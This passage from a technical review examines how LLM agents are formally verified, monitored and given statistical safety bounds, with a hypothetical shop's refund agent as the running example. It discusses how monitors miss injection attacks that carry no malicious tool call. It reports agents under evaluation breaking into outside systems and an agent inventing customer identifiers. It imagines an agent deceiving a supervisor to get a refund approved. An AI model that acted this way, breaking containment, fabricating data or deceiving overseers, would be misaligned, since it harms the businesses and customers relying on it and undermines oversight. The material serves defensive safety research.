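If approvals can expire, *A* could fall after a payment and make the inequality false even though nobody had done anything wrong. In that case, the owner should prove that each payment was within the limit when the software made it, rather than that the inequality always holds.

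### A proof over every possible action

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply this kind of argument to the general-purpose software that runs an agent. Their proof concerns the action boundary, the interface at which a model's output becomes a tool call with an effect outside the agent. They assume the model may return any typed action, meaning any item on a fixed list with arguments of the right kinds. The result is a universal guarantee, a proof that a property holds for every possible model output, given stated assumptions about the surrounding software.

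The proof uses two descriptions of the software. One is a simple model of what the software is allowed to do, and the other is a more detailed model of how it works. The theorem assumes two things about them:

1. The simple model obeys the policy at every step, for every sequence of actions the language model might choose.
2. The detailed model matches the simple one. They start in corresponding states, and every step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the simple one with the same action and a corresponding effect. If the simple step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step.

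From any run of the detailed model, one can then build a corresponding run of the simple model, step by step. The simple run obeys the policy by the first assumption, so the detailed run does too by the second. Moon and Varshney checked the argument in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool.

A third assumption connects the models to the deployed system. Every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the interface and appear in the model. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. In the shop, this means only the refund software holds the password to the payment account. If the agent can also run programs on a machine that stores the password, it can pay customers directly. The theorem is still true, but it no longer protects the shop's money. Staff can also break the assumption by making refunds by hand on the payment company's website, which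 makes *S* too low unless the software reads the total from the payment company.

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy let the agent read files only in its workspace, call only listed tools and take up to a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the resulting Python program recorded only permitted ones. Whether the method scales to larger frameworks, which have many more kinds of action, is still untested.

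The guarantee is stronger when the interface is narrower. A limit on refunds is useful because `refund` does only one thing. If the list of actions includes "run any shell command", a proof that the agent uses only listed actions rules out very little.

### Rules, contracts and checked workflows

Most tools for restricting agents check actions against rules without proving anything about the software that does the checking. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, one rule applies before any bank transfer and asks the user to confirm it if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses stop the run, carry out a preset action or ask a language model to re-examine the plan.

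They report that such rules prevented over 90 percent of unsafe code executions, eliminated hazardous actions in ten categories of tasks for simulated robots, and kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario they tested. Each check took milliseconds. The monitor may have applied its rules correctly even when unsafe code got through, since the rules may not have described every unsafe program. A rule that responds by stopping the run works whatever the model does, but one that responds by having a model re-examine its plan is only as reliable as that model.

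ContrAgent's contracts can refer to earlier steps and separate what the agent must do from what its surroundings must supply. A refund contract might assume that a policy service provides valid authorisation data and require the agent to stay within the authorised limit. If the service sends bad data, the report attributes the failure to the service, not the agent.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains with written procedures. Some tasks ask for something the procedure permits, and others for something it forbids. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the average results were:

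| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent, as one would expect of a check outside the model. However, the researchers built the contracts from the same procedures that define the benchmark's forbidden tasks, so these rules were less likely to miss something than a shop's own rules would be. Two of the three authors are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

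*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It annotates each step of a workflow with the conditions the step requires and the conditions it should establish. The checker then looks for steps whose required conditions are not met, such as one that relies on evidence from an earlier step but cannot access it.

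The proof shows that the plan is coherent if the model performs each step correctly. It doesn't cover the case where the model fails, so it isn't a guarantee that holds whatever the model does. Across five models, workflows that passed the check solved 58.3 percent of 50 hard coding tasks, against 43.5 percent for workflows that failed it. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 36.6 and 27.5 percent. These averages come from only three passing and three failing workflows per benchmark, and the passing ones may have been better written in other ways too.

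*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a trade-off between checking a workflow before deployment and monitoring the agent as it runs. A check before deployment can cover every run of a workflow, but only if the workflow is fixed and finite. A monitor can handle plans the agent makes up as it goes, but can't take account of actions the agent hasn't chosen yet.

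### Do blocked agents finish their tasks?

A proof that an agent never takes a bad action doesn't show that it will finish its work, because an agent that does nothing breaks no safety rule. Blocking an action can also leave a task half done. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that a payment of 140 dollars is on its way, and then the supervisor refuses to approve it. The monitor correctly blocks the payment, but what the agent told the customer is now false.

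In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much such checks hinder agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, over 2,970 runs in total. In one set-up, the agent acted directly. In another, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier, which received the safety rules and could reject an action before it took effect. A run counted as a safe success if it reached the right result without breaking a rule.

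| Model and tasks | Success, acting directly | Success, with verifier | Safe success, acting directly | Safe success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The set-up with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. In retail, the verifier caught 94 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals. Sah and colleagues conclude that it recognises violations well, but that agents can't find a safe alternative after a rejection.

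Their data only weakly support that conclusion. Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and overall success barely changed. Among runs with a verifier, those with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, against 21.3 percent for runs with neither. Agents therefore did almost as badly when nothing blocked them. The 94 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the retail results, where nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes remained unsafe. The verifier may have missed the most common violation, the use of invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues note that verifiers working from text have difficulty establishing where an identifier came from.

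In one example, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted it. This run had no verifier, so a block can't have been the cause, although Dantas and colleagues interpret such inventions as a way round a blocked path. They rate the certainty of the evidence for the verifier tax as very low because it rests on one unreplicated study.

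The study also tested a check that, unlike the refund monitor, used a language model as its verifier. After three rejections in one turn, the software let the last proposal through, though this happened in only 28 runs. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the verifier with a program that rejects any identifier that no earlier tool call has returned. This is another past-time rule, although a shop would also have to accept order numbers that the customer supplied.

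ContrAgent's results suggest that enforcement need not greatly reduce how many permitted tasks an agent completes. With a more capable model and a monitor that told the agent which step was missing, the average completion rate fell only from 91 to 90 percent. The largest fall was in healthcare, from 90 to 83 percent, because the agent received the explanation but didn't try again. Dantas and colleagues describe another system, Agent-C, that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one and completed more tasks as a result. The effect of blocking on task completion therefore seems to depend on what happens after an action is blocked.

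### Free text, wrong rules and incomplete interfaces

Even a correct monitor can't check what free text means. The type of `send_message` allows any words, so software can check the recipient and the length but not whether the message is true. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee. Free text can also undermine a rule about typed actions. If the agent gives the supervisor a false reason for a refund and the supervisor approves it, the approval rule holds but the shop still loses money.

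Xiao and colleagues met this limit when they replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the results of tool calls. ContrAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent across 22 models. Of the attacks it missed, 82 percent made no malicious tool call. In some, the attacker only wanted certain text in the agent's reply. The remaining 18 percent used tool calls whose arguments were legitimate values.

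A second objection is that the rules may be wrong, and a proof tool won't necessarily expose the error. In their experiment, Moon and Varshney gave a language model a template for the safety rules and access to the agent's code. When the template had no field for one of the agent's effects, the model left the nearest equivalent field empty. The rule about that field was then true only because it had nothing to apply to. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification also passed three quality checks. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each rule applies to at least one case that can occur. The shop's owner could run a similar check by sending the monitor a refund that it should block.

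Besides mistranslating ordinary language into logic, a model can write incomplete rules. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write the rules for robots, 96 percent of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the hazards. Rules in a large set may also contradict each other. ContrAgent searches for groups of contracts that no run can satisfy together, so that someone can correct them before the agent gets stuck.

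The third objection concerns effect exclusivity, because a real agent may have ways to act that the formal model omits. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into other organisations' systems. Flaws in the underlying software can also open such routes. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let programs gain extra privileges. They recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach if it gets past the interface. This is sensible, but the sandbox comes without a proof, so the combination no longer guarantees protection against every effect.

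### Checking what an agent produces

An owner can check what an agent makes instead of restricting its actions. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to rewrite the refund software. The owner can demand a proof that *S* ≤ max(100, *A*) along with the code, and run a proof checker on both. Checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it is difficult, so a persuasive agent has no advantage over an honest one. The owner still has to trust the checker and make sure the inequality is the right thing to prove.

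Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, extends this strategy to an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

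ARIA, a British public research funder, based a programme on similar ideas. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann drops the gatekeeper aim because timely international agreement has become less likely. AI had also progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training models to building tools for modelling and proof.

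The programme now concentrates on verifying what AI produces, beginning with software security. Ammann points to an earlier American military programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The thesis also covers physical systems such as power grids, where AI could search for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system has the desired property. One kind is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system. If the number keeps falling until the system settles, the system is stable. Winikoff's proof about the rubbish-collecting robot used a falling number similarly. A neural network can propose a Lyapunov function, and a small, trusted program can check it.

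In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, while the worst dangers of AI lie in the physical world. To prove that an AI system won't help cause an epidemic, someone would need an accurate model of biology and human behaviour, and detailed, current measurements of the world. They would also have to keep inspecting the real equipment to confirm that it matches the model. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

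One reply is that a guarantee can be useful without being certain. Ammann's thesis allows specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and models that represent uncertainty about the world. Ammann also proposes monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model. He partly agrees with Dickson about inspection, since the thesis lists as an open problem how to show that a proof belongs to the system in question.

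These measures reduce the risk of relying on a wrong model but can't eliminate it, since a probability calculated from a wrong model may be wrong too. Dickson's objection is weakest when the property concerns software. The refund limit restricts payments that the shop's program makes, so proving it requires no model of the customer. Proving the resolution property would require one, to predict whether a refund, a replacement or an explanation will solve the customer's problem.

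## Can behaviour that varies be given a probabilistic bound?

No monitor can enforce the resolution property, because whether a refund solves the problem depends on the customer. The shop can still count how many customers write again within 14 days and use that count to calculate an upper limit on the share who do. This limit is a probabilistic bound that holds at a stated confidence level and for a stated distribution of conditions.

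Variation between an agent's runs does not by itself rule out a probabilistic bound, because independent draws from one distribution also vary, as rolls of the same die do. Bensalem and colleagues argue that agents break the standard statistical assumption of such draws because identical instructions can produce different plans, but that variation is consistent with the assumption. Their better reason is that each step of a run depends on the steps before it, so the steps should not be treated as independent. Whole runs can still be independent if each one starts from the same memory and none affects the next.

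### What a clean record shows

Let *p* be the share of runs that violate a property, taken over all the complaints the shop receives and all the random choices the agent makes. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all comply is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

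The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

This derivation doesn't require the runs to resemble each other. The agent could use different tools and different words in all 300 runs, and the bound would be the same. We can also calculate a bound when the agent commits some violations. With one violation in 300 runs the bound is 1.6 percent, and with three it is 2.6 percent.

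The 95 percent describes the method. If the shop calculated such bounds for many agents, at most 5 percent of the bounds would be too low. The 95 percent is not the probability that this particular agent is below its bound. That probability would depend on what the owner believed before the test.

The bound also holds only if the test oracle catches every violation. If it catches only 80 percent, the owner has to divide the bound by 0.8, so 300 clean runs give 1.24 percent instead of 0.99. If the shop tests 20 properties at 95 percent confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64 percent. To be 95 percent sure of all 20, it needs 99.75 percent confidence in each, which takes about 600 clean runs instead of 300 for the same bound.

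### Stopping when the numbers look good

The formula requires the owner to choose *n* in advance. An owner who restarts the count after every violation will eventually get 300 clean runs in a row from almost any agent. If the true violation rate is 1 percent, this takes about 1,900 runs on average.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe a test that remains valid however often people look at the results. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the agent's chance of complying is never above some level *p*₀. The owner starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

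1 + *λ*(*y* − *p*₀)

where *y* is 1 if the run complied and 0 if it didn't. The owner picks *λ*, the size of the bet, before the run. If the hypothesis is true, the stake can't grow on average, and a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. An owner whose stake reaches 20 can therefore stop and reject the hypothesis with 95 percent confidence.

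For *p*₀ = 0.99 and *λ* = 0.5, each compliant run multiplies the stake by 1.005 and each violation multiplies it by 0.505. An agent with no violations needs 601 runs, and each violation adds about 137 more. With *λ* close to its maximum, an agent with no violations needs only about 300 runs, but a single violation removes nearly the whole stake.

Once the stake has reached 20, the certificate is permanent. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that their software keeps it through 340 failures in a row. This is mathematically correct, because the certificate is evidence only that the agent's chance of complying was above 99 percent at some point. That chance may since have fallen, so the shop would still need a drift alarm.

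### When a thousand runs count as 182

Test sets are usually small, so testers run each task several times. Those repetitions are not independent samples of the agent's work, because an agent that misreads a complaint once will probably misread it again. If *k* tasks each get *m* runs, and two runs of the same task have correlation *ρ*, the results are about as informative as

*n*ₑ = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

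independent runs. For 100 tasks, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. If none of the thousand runs violates the property, the bound is then about 1.6 percent, not 0.3.

Repeating each task more often barely helps. With 100 runs per task, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to 198 independent ones, and further repetition can't raise that figure above 200 (*k*/*ρ*). Testing 100 new tasks once each would add more than the extra repetition does. The tasks must be really new, however, because the agent might misread a hundred paraphrases of the kettle complaint in the same way.

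A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, at least for task success. Here *ρ* is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. The airline results on Princeton HAL's dashboard, corrected for the small number of runs, imply a *ρ* of roughly 0.45 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.6 for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 for GPT-5.2. Rule violations may be more or less correlated than task success.

The formula is a rule of thumb, because the exact bound also depends on how the violations are spread over the tasks. An owner who doesn't know the correlation can count tasks instead of runs. If all 100 tasks are clean in all ten runs, then at most 2.95 percent of tasks would produce any violation in ten runs, at 95 percent confidence. The same bound applies to the violation rate of a single run, which can't be higher than the rate for ten runs. This version requires only that the tasks are independent.

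### Small failures in long runs

If an agent fails on 0.1 percent of its steps and the steps are independent, its chance of failing at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the agent can fail on only about one step in 10,000.

Dependence between steps can't make this much worse, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the chances for the individual steps, which is 10 percent here. It can be much lower if the failures cluster in a few bad runs. An owner who records only whether each run contained a violation doesn't need to estimate the dependence, because the count of failed runs already reflects it.

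### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds such probabilities into a specification. A contract has preconditions, hard constraints that must hold at every step, soft constraints that the agent may break briefly, and recovery actions for the soft ones. An agent (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies the contract over a session of *T* steps if two conditions hold:

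- with probability at least *p*, the agent meets every hard constraint at every step;
- with probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft constraints that the agent meets falls below 1 − *δ*, it returns to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps.

For the shop, the approval rule would be a hard constraint. Soft constraints might cover a polite tone or the length of messages. With ten soft constraints and *δ* = 0.1, the agent may break one of them at any time, but if it breaks two at once, it must recover within *k* steps.

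The probability of compliance can be much higher if an agent is allowed to repair its violations. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent complies on 99 percent of steps and repairs 95 percent of its violations in time. Over 100 steps, it has a 36.6 percent chance of committing no violations and at least a 95 percent chance of repairing every violation it commits. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear expression is only a lower bound. If violations and repairs are independent, as the proof assumes, the exact probability is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95.1 percent, which still decays exponentially, at about a twentieth of the rate. The higher figure includes runs in which the agent committed violations and repaired them, so recovery helps only with violations that someone can undo. An agent can apologise for a rude message, but it can't recall money it has paid to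 the wrong account.

Bhardwaj also gives a bound on drift. The drift score *D* runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of broken constraints with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between current and baseline actions. The theory assumes that *D* follows

d*D* = (*α* − *γD*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*

where *α* is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, *γ* is the strength with which enforcement pulls it back, and *σ* d*W* is random noise. This is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists use for a particle on a spring that other particles keep hitting. In the long run, *D* averages *α*/*γ*, and the chance that it exceeds that average by *η* is at most exp(−*γη*²/*σ*²). If *α* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 0.1, for example, the average drift is 0.2 and the chance of a score above 0.5 is at most 1.1 percent.

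The conclusion depends on how well the equation describes the agent. The equation treats drift like the motion of a particle on a spring, which doesn't fit an agent whose model is replaced or one that works well for weeks and then falls into a loop. Bhardwaj's inference that mean drift stays below 1 whenever *γ* is greater than *α* is almost trivial, since a score between 0 and 1 can average 1 only if it is always 1.

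In 1,980 sessions with seven models, Bhardwaj reports drift below 0.27 and 88 to 100 percent compliance with hard constraints. These measurements are useful even without the equation. The lower end of the compliance range shows that a contract doesn't guarantee compliance. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, but those agents had no contract to check their behaviour against.

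Readers need to know which definition a certificate uses, because *p*, *δ* and *k* are not defined the same way in every paper and a certificate under one definition does not count under another. Bensalem and colleagues describe *δ* as a confidence parameter and *k* as the length of a window. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes statistical tests for agents, requires the measured compliance rate over *k* observations to exceed *p* while drift stays below *δ*. It argues that an agent that passes its test satisfies the contract, but its proof sketch covers only the compliance rate, not drift.

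### When agents share their mistakes

Companies often connect several agents in a chain, or have one check another. The usual calculation multiplies their success rates. In an example from Bhardwaj's first paper, five agents each meet their contract 95 percent of the time and four handoffs each work 98 percent of the time, which gives a product of 71 percent. Multiplying is justified only if, given that each handoff has worked, the agents fail independently.

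*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested that assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code rather than a language model scored the results. When both agents used the same model, Mistral Small 24B, they failed together on 90.0 percent of the tasks on which either failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference. Some of the overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent can mislead the second, but that wouldn't explain why the choice of model matters.

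Whether shared failures make the product of the agents' success rates too high or too low depends on how the agents are combined. Suppose two agents each succeed 90 percent of the time and form a chain, so both have to succeed. Multiplying their success rates gives 81 percent, but if they always fail together, the true figure is 90 percent. The product is then too low, which is the safe direction. Bhardwaj's first paper warned that a shared model would make the product too high for a chain, and the second corrects this.

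Wrongly assuming that agents fail independently is dangerous when one agent checks another's work. If each misses 10 percent of wrong refunds independently, both miss 1 percent. If their failures overlap by 90 percent, meaning that both agents miss 90 percent of the wrong refunds that at least one misses, both miss 9.5 percent of all wrong refunds. A shop that added a second copy of its agent as a reviewer would then reduce missed refunds only from 10 to 9.5 percent, although the shop would have calculated a tenfold improvement. The 90 percent figure is only an illustration, because overlap depends on how often each agent fails as well as on how closely their failures are linked. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that measures affected by failure rates in this way can even reverse the order of two conditions.

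Without any assumption about how the agents' successes depend on each other, the only safe lower bound on the chance that every agent in a chain succeeds is 100 percent minus the sum of their failure rates. For four agents that each succeed 75 percent of the time, that is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this bound by also measuring how often groups of agents succeed together. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A computer searches every assignment of probabilities to these patterns that fits the measurements, within their margins of error, and finds the lowest chance that all four succeed. With data on single agents and pairs from 717 tasks, the lower bound was 24.6 percent. Adding data on groups of three raised it to 41.2 percent.

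They also explain why fitting a statistical model of the dependence is risky. Suppose three agents each succeed 60 percent of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5 percent of the time. A common model, the Gaussian copula, then puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2 percent. Another distribution with the same individual and pairwise success rates puts it at 33.0 percent. If the second distribution is the true one, fitting the copula to more data will narrow the interval around 39.2 percent until it excludes 33.0 percent. Running the whole chain and counting its failures avoids this problem, so it is the better option for an owner where possible.

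### Conditional probabilities for layers of checks

Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing an agent's safety into three layers. Their example is a robot in a care home. The first layer checks its plan against the instructions and house rules, the second checks whether conditions in the building permit the plan, and the third controls speed and force as the robot moves. The chance that all three work is exactly

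P(safe) = P(*U*) × P(*O* | *U*) × P(*F* | *U* and *O*)

where *U*, *O* and *F* mean that the first, second and third layer work, and the bar means "given that". No independence is necessary. The tester measures the second layer only on plans that the first has handled correctly, and the third only on cases that both have handled correctly.

The paper's numerical example shows how easily such estimates go wrong. The robot's three layers fail in 5, 10 and 8 percent of cases, each pair fails together in 2 percent, and all three fail together in 0.4 percent. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 5 + 10 + 8 − 6 + 0.4 = 17.4 percent, so the robot is safe in 82.6 percent of cases. But the paper also calculates the same quantity as 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, which gives 85.7 percent. The last two factors should be 0.916 and 0.949, the conditional probabilities that fit the failure rates, and with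 these the product is 82.6 percent. The paper also lists 83.0 percent as a lower bound on safety, which can't be right because the exact value is lower. The figures are invented, but a team that estimated each factor from different data could make the same mistake without noticing.

### Markov chains learned from an agent's records

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict violations in a particular run while the agent is working, which a bound on the average run can't do. A domain expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts how often the agent moves from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on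 the current one.

The chain gives the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. At each step, using invented numbers, the robot turns the stove off with probability 0.7, stays in the kitchen with the stove still on with probability 0.2, and leaves the stove unattended for too long with probability 0.1. If *x* is the chance that it eventually leaves the stove unattended for too long, then *x* = 0.1 + 0.2*x*, so *x* = 0.125. The chance of staying safe is therefore 87.5 percent, so the monitor steps in if the owner has set a minimum of 90 percent.

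Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two kinds of intervention on household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor stops most runs, which is how it prevents most of the unsafe ones. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead keeps the agent far more useful, but depends on the model to respond sensibly. In driving simulations, where the system under test was not a language model, a threshold of 30 percent gave no false alarms, while a threshold of 50 percent gave false alarms in 75 percent of safe scenarios.

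The method comes with a theorem that, with enough recorded runs, the chain's estimate will be within a chosen distance of the true probability, at a chosen confidence. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each for 95 percent confidence in an error below 0.1, but they used 30. Their results therefore show that the monitor was useful in these tests, but the guarantee does not apply to its probabilities. An error of 0.1 is also large, since an estimate of 95 percent would be compatible with a true probability of about 85 percent.

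More data wouldn't remove the assumption that only the present state matters. If the shop's agent stores a note that kettle refunds are always approved, its next action depends on that note, which the yes-or-no facts leave out. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover errors from a badly chosen set of facts.

### Bounds from the model's own probabilities

All these methods estimate probabilities from samples, but for a single response, someone with full access to the model can calculate them from its token probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025) does this to find strict upper and lower bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a rule. It explores possible responses token by token, starting with promising branches, and drops a branch as soon as it breaks the rule. Suppose finished responses that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.90, branches that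 have broken it have 0.04, and unexplored branches have 0.06. The probability of compliance must then lie between 0.90 and 0.96, and further exploration narrows that range.

This bound has no confidence level because it involves no sampling. It requires that no continuation can repair a violation, so it suits safety properties. It also applies to only one prompt at a time. The shop's agent receives replies from customers and tools during a run, and the model assigns no probabilities to those. A shop that rents its model may not be able to see the token probabilities.

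C3LLM, a certification method from the same year, covers whole conversations. It arranges possible user messages in a graph that links messages with similar meanings, then samples conversations by following random paths through the graph. It uses standard confidence intervals to bound the probability of a catastrophic response. For the worst model tested, the lower bound was as high as 70 percent, which is strong evidence that the model is unsafe in those conversations. A low upper bound would be weaker evidence of safety, because real users don't choose their messages by following random paths through a graph.

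Some behaviours are too rare for either approach. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. For each query in a test set, they estimate the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is far too small for the behaviour to appear in ordinary sampling. The largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and on a suitable logarithmic scale the extreme values lie close to a straight line. They extend this line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the test.

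Such a forecast could warn a developer of a problem that a test set is too small to reveal. It is not a bound, because the trend may change beyond the data and the forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test.

### New customers and attackers

A bound of 1 percent from last month's complaints covers this month's only if they come from the same distribution. The owner can allow for a limited change. If a share *w* of conversations is of a new kind that nobody has tested, the overall violation rate is at most

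(1 − *w*)*p* + *w*

because in the worst case the agent fails on all of the new ones. With *p* at 1 percent and *w* at 5 percent, the limit rises to just under 6 percent. An operating envelope helps to keep *w* small, though only against differences that software can recognise. An update to the model may change *p* itself, and then the formula no longer applies.

Attackers are a harder problem because they choose the input. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the agent promise a customer something the shop doesn't offer. A test of 300 random complaints has a 0.3 percent chance of including it. A customer who finds that wording can use it every time and post it online, so the violation rate among those who copy it is close to 100 percent. Random sampling therefore can't support a claim about attackers. Testers can search for such wordings, but if they find none, an attacker who is better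 at searching may still find one.

### Failure rates too low to test

A shop might accept one wrong refund in a thousand, but regulators ask for far lower failure rates in systems that can kill people. A common target for aircraft is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the formula used for the refunds, showing that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years on a thousand machines. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing can't establish such rates. They also rejected running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because no feasible experiment could confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates. Agents that share a model raise the same problem,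 because their failures can overlap.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how much confidence a clean record should give. Suppose someone begins with no idea of the failure rate and considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* clean runs, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is

∫(1 − *p*)²ⁿ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1)

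which is about one half. After 300 clean conversations, the shop's owner should give only even odds that the next 300 will be clean, and after 3,000 only even odds for the next 3,000. To be confident about a long future, the owner needs either a much longer past or some other evidence.

Other evidence can help a great deal. Suppose a proof and a careful review make an assessor 90 percent sure that a program has no relevant fault. After *n* clean runs, the chance of a failure in the next *n* is then at most 2.6 percent, instead of about 50, however often a faulty program would fail. The assessor has to justify the 90 percent, which is much easier for a program of a few hundred lines than for a language model, where nobody knows how to do it.

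Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore recommend placing little trust in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can verify. The arithmetic for such a guard comes from earlier work by Littlewood and Rushby. A harmful action gets through only if the agent attempts it and the guard has a fault, so

P(harm) ≤ P(the agent attempts it) × P(the guard has a fault)

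The probabilities for an agent and its monitor can be multiplied, although those for two agents can't, because the monitor's figure is the chance that it contains a fault, not a failure rate. Whether it contains a fault doesn't depend on which complaint comes in. If the agent attempts an unapproved refund in at most 1 percent of conversations, and the chance that the refund monitor has a relevant fault is 0.1 percent, the probability of an unapproved refund in a given conversation is at most one in 100,000. Showing the same bound by testing the agent alone would take 300,000 conversations without a failure, or more than eight years at 100 a day. If an attacker makes the agent attempt such refunds every time, the probability that one gets through is still at most 0.1 percent.

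A guard can provide this assurance only for properties it can check. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car must recognise other vehicles, so it may itself need machine learning. The shop has no guard that can check the resolution property, so the best it can get is a bound from its own records.

### What a bound has to state

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate as a bound together with its assumptions and its scope, which includes the mix of tasks, the model versions and the way the agents are connected. They add that it doesn't carry over to a different mix, model or arrangement. Suppose the shop takes a random sample of 400 complaints from one quarter, and 60 of those customers contact it again about the same order within 14 days. The rate is 15 percent, and the 95 percent upper bound is 18 percent. A complete statement of the result would contain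 six items:

| Item | The shop's statement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The customer contacts the shop again about the same order within 14 days | Readers take the figure for unsolved problems, which it only approximates |
| Distribution | Written complaints in English about orders under 500 dollars, handled by one named model version | The shop applies the figure to telephone calls |
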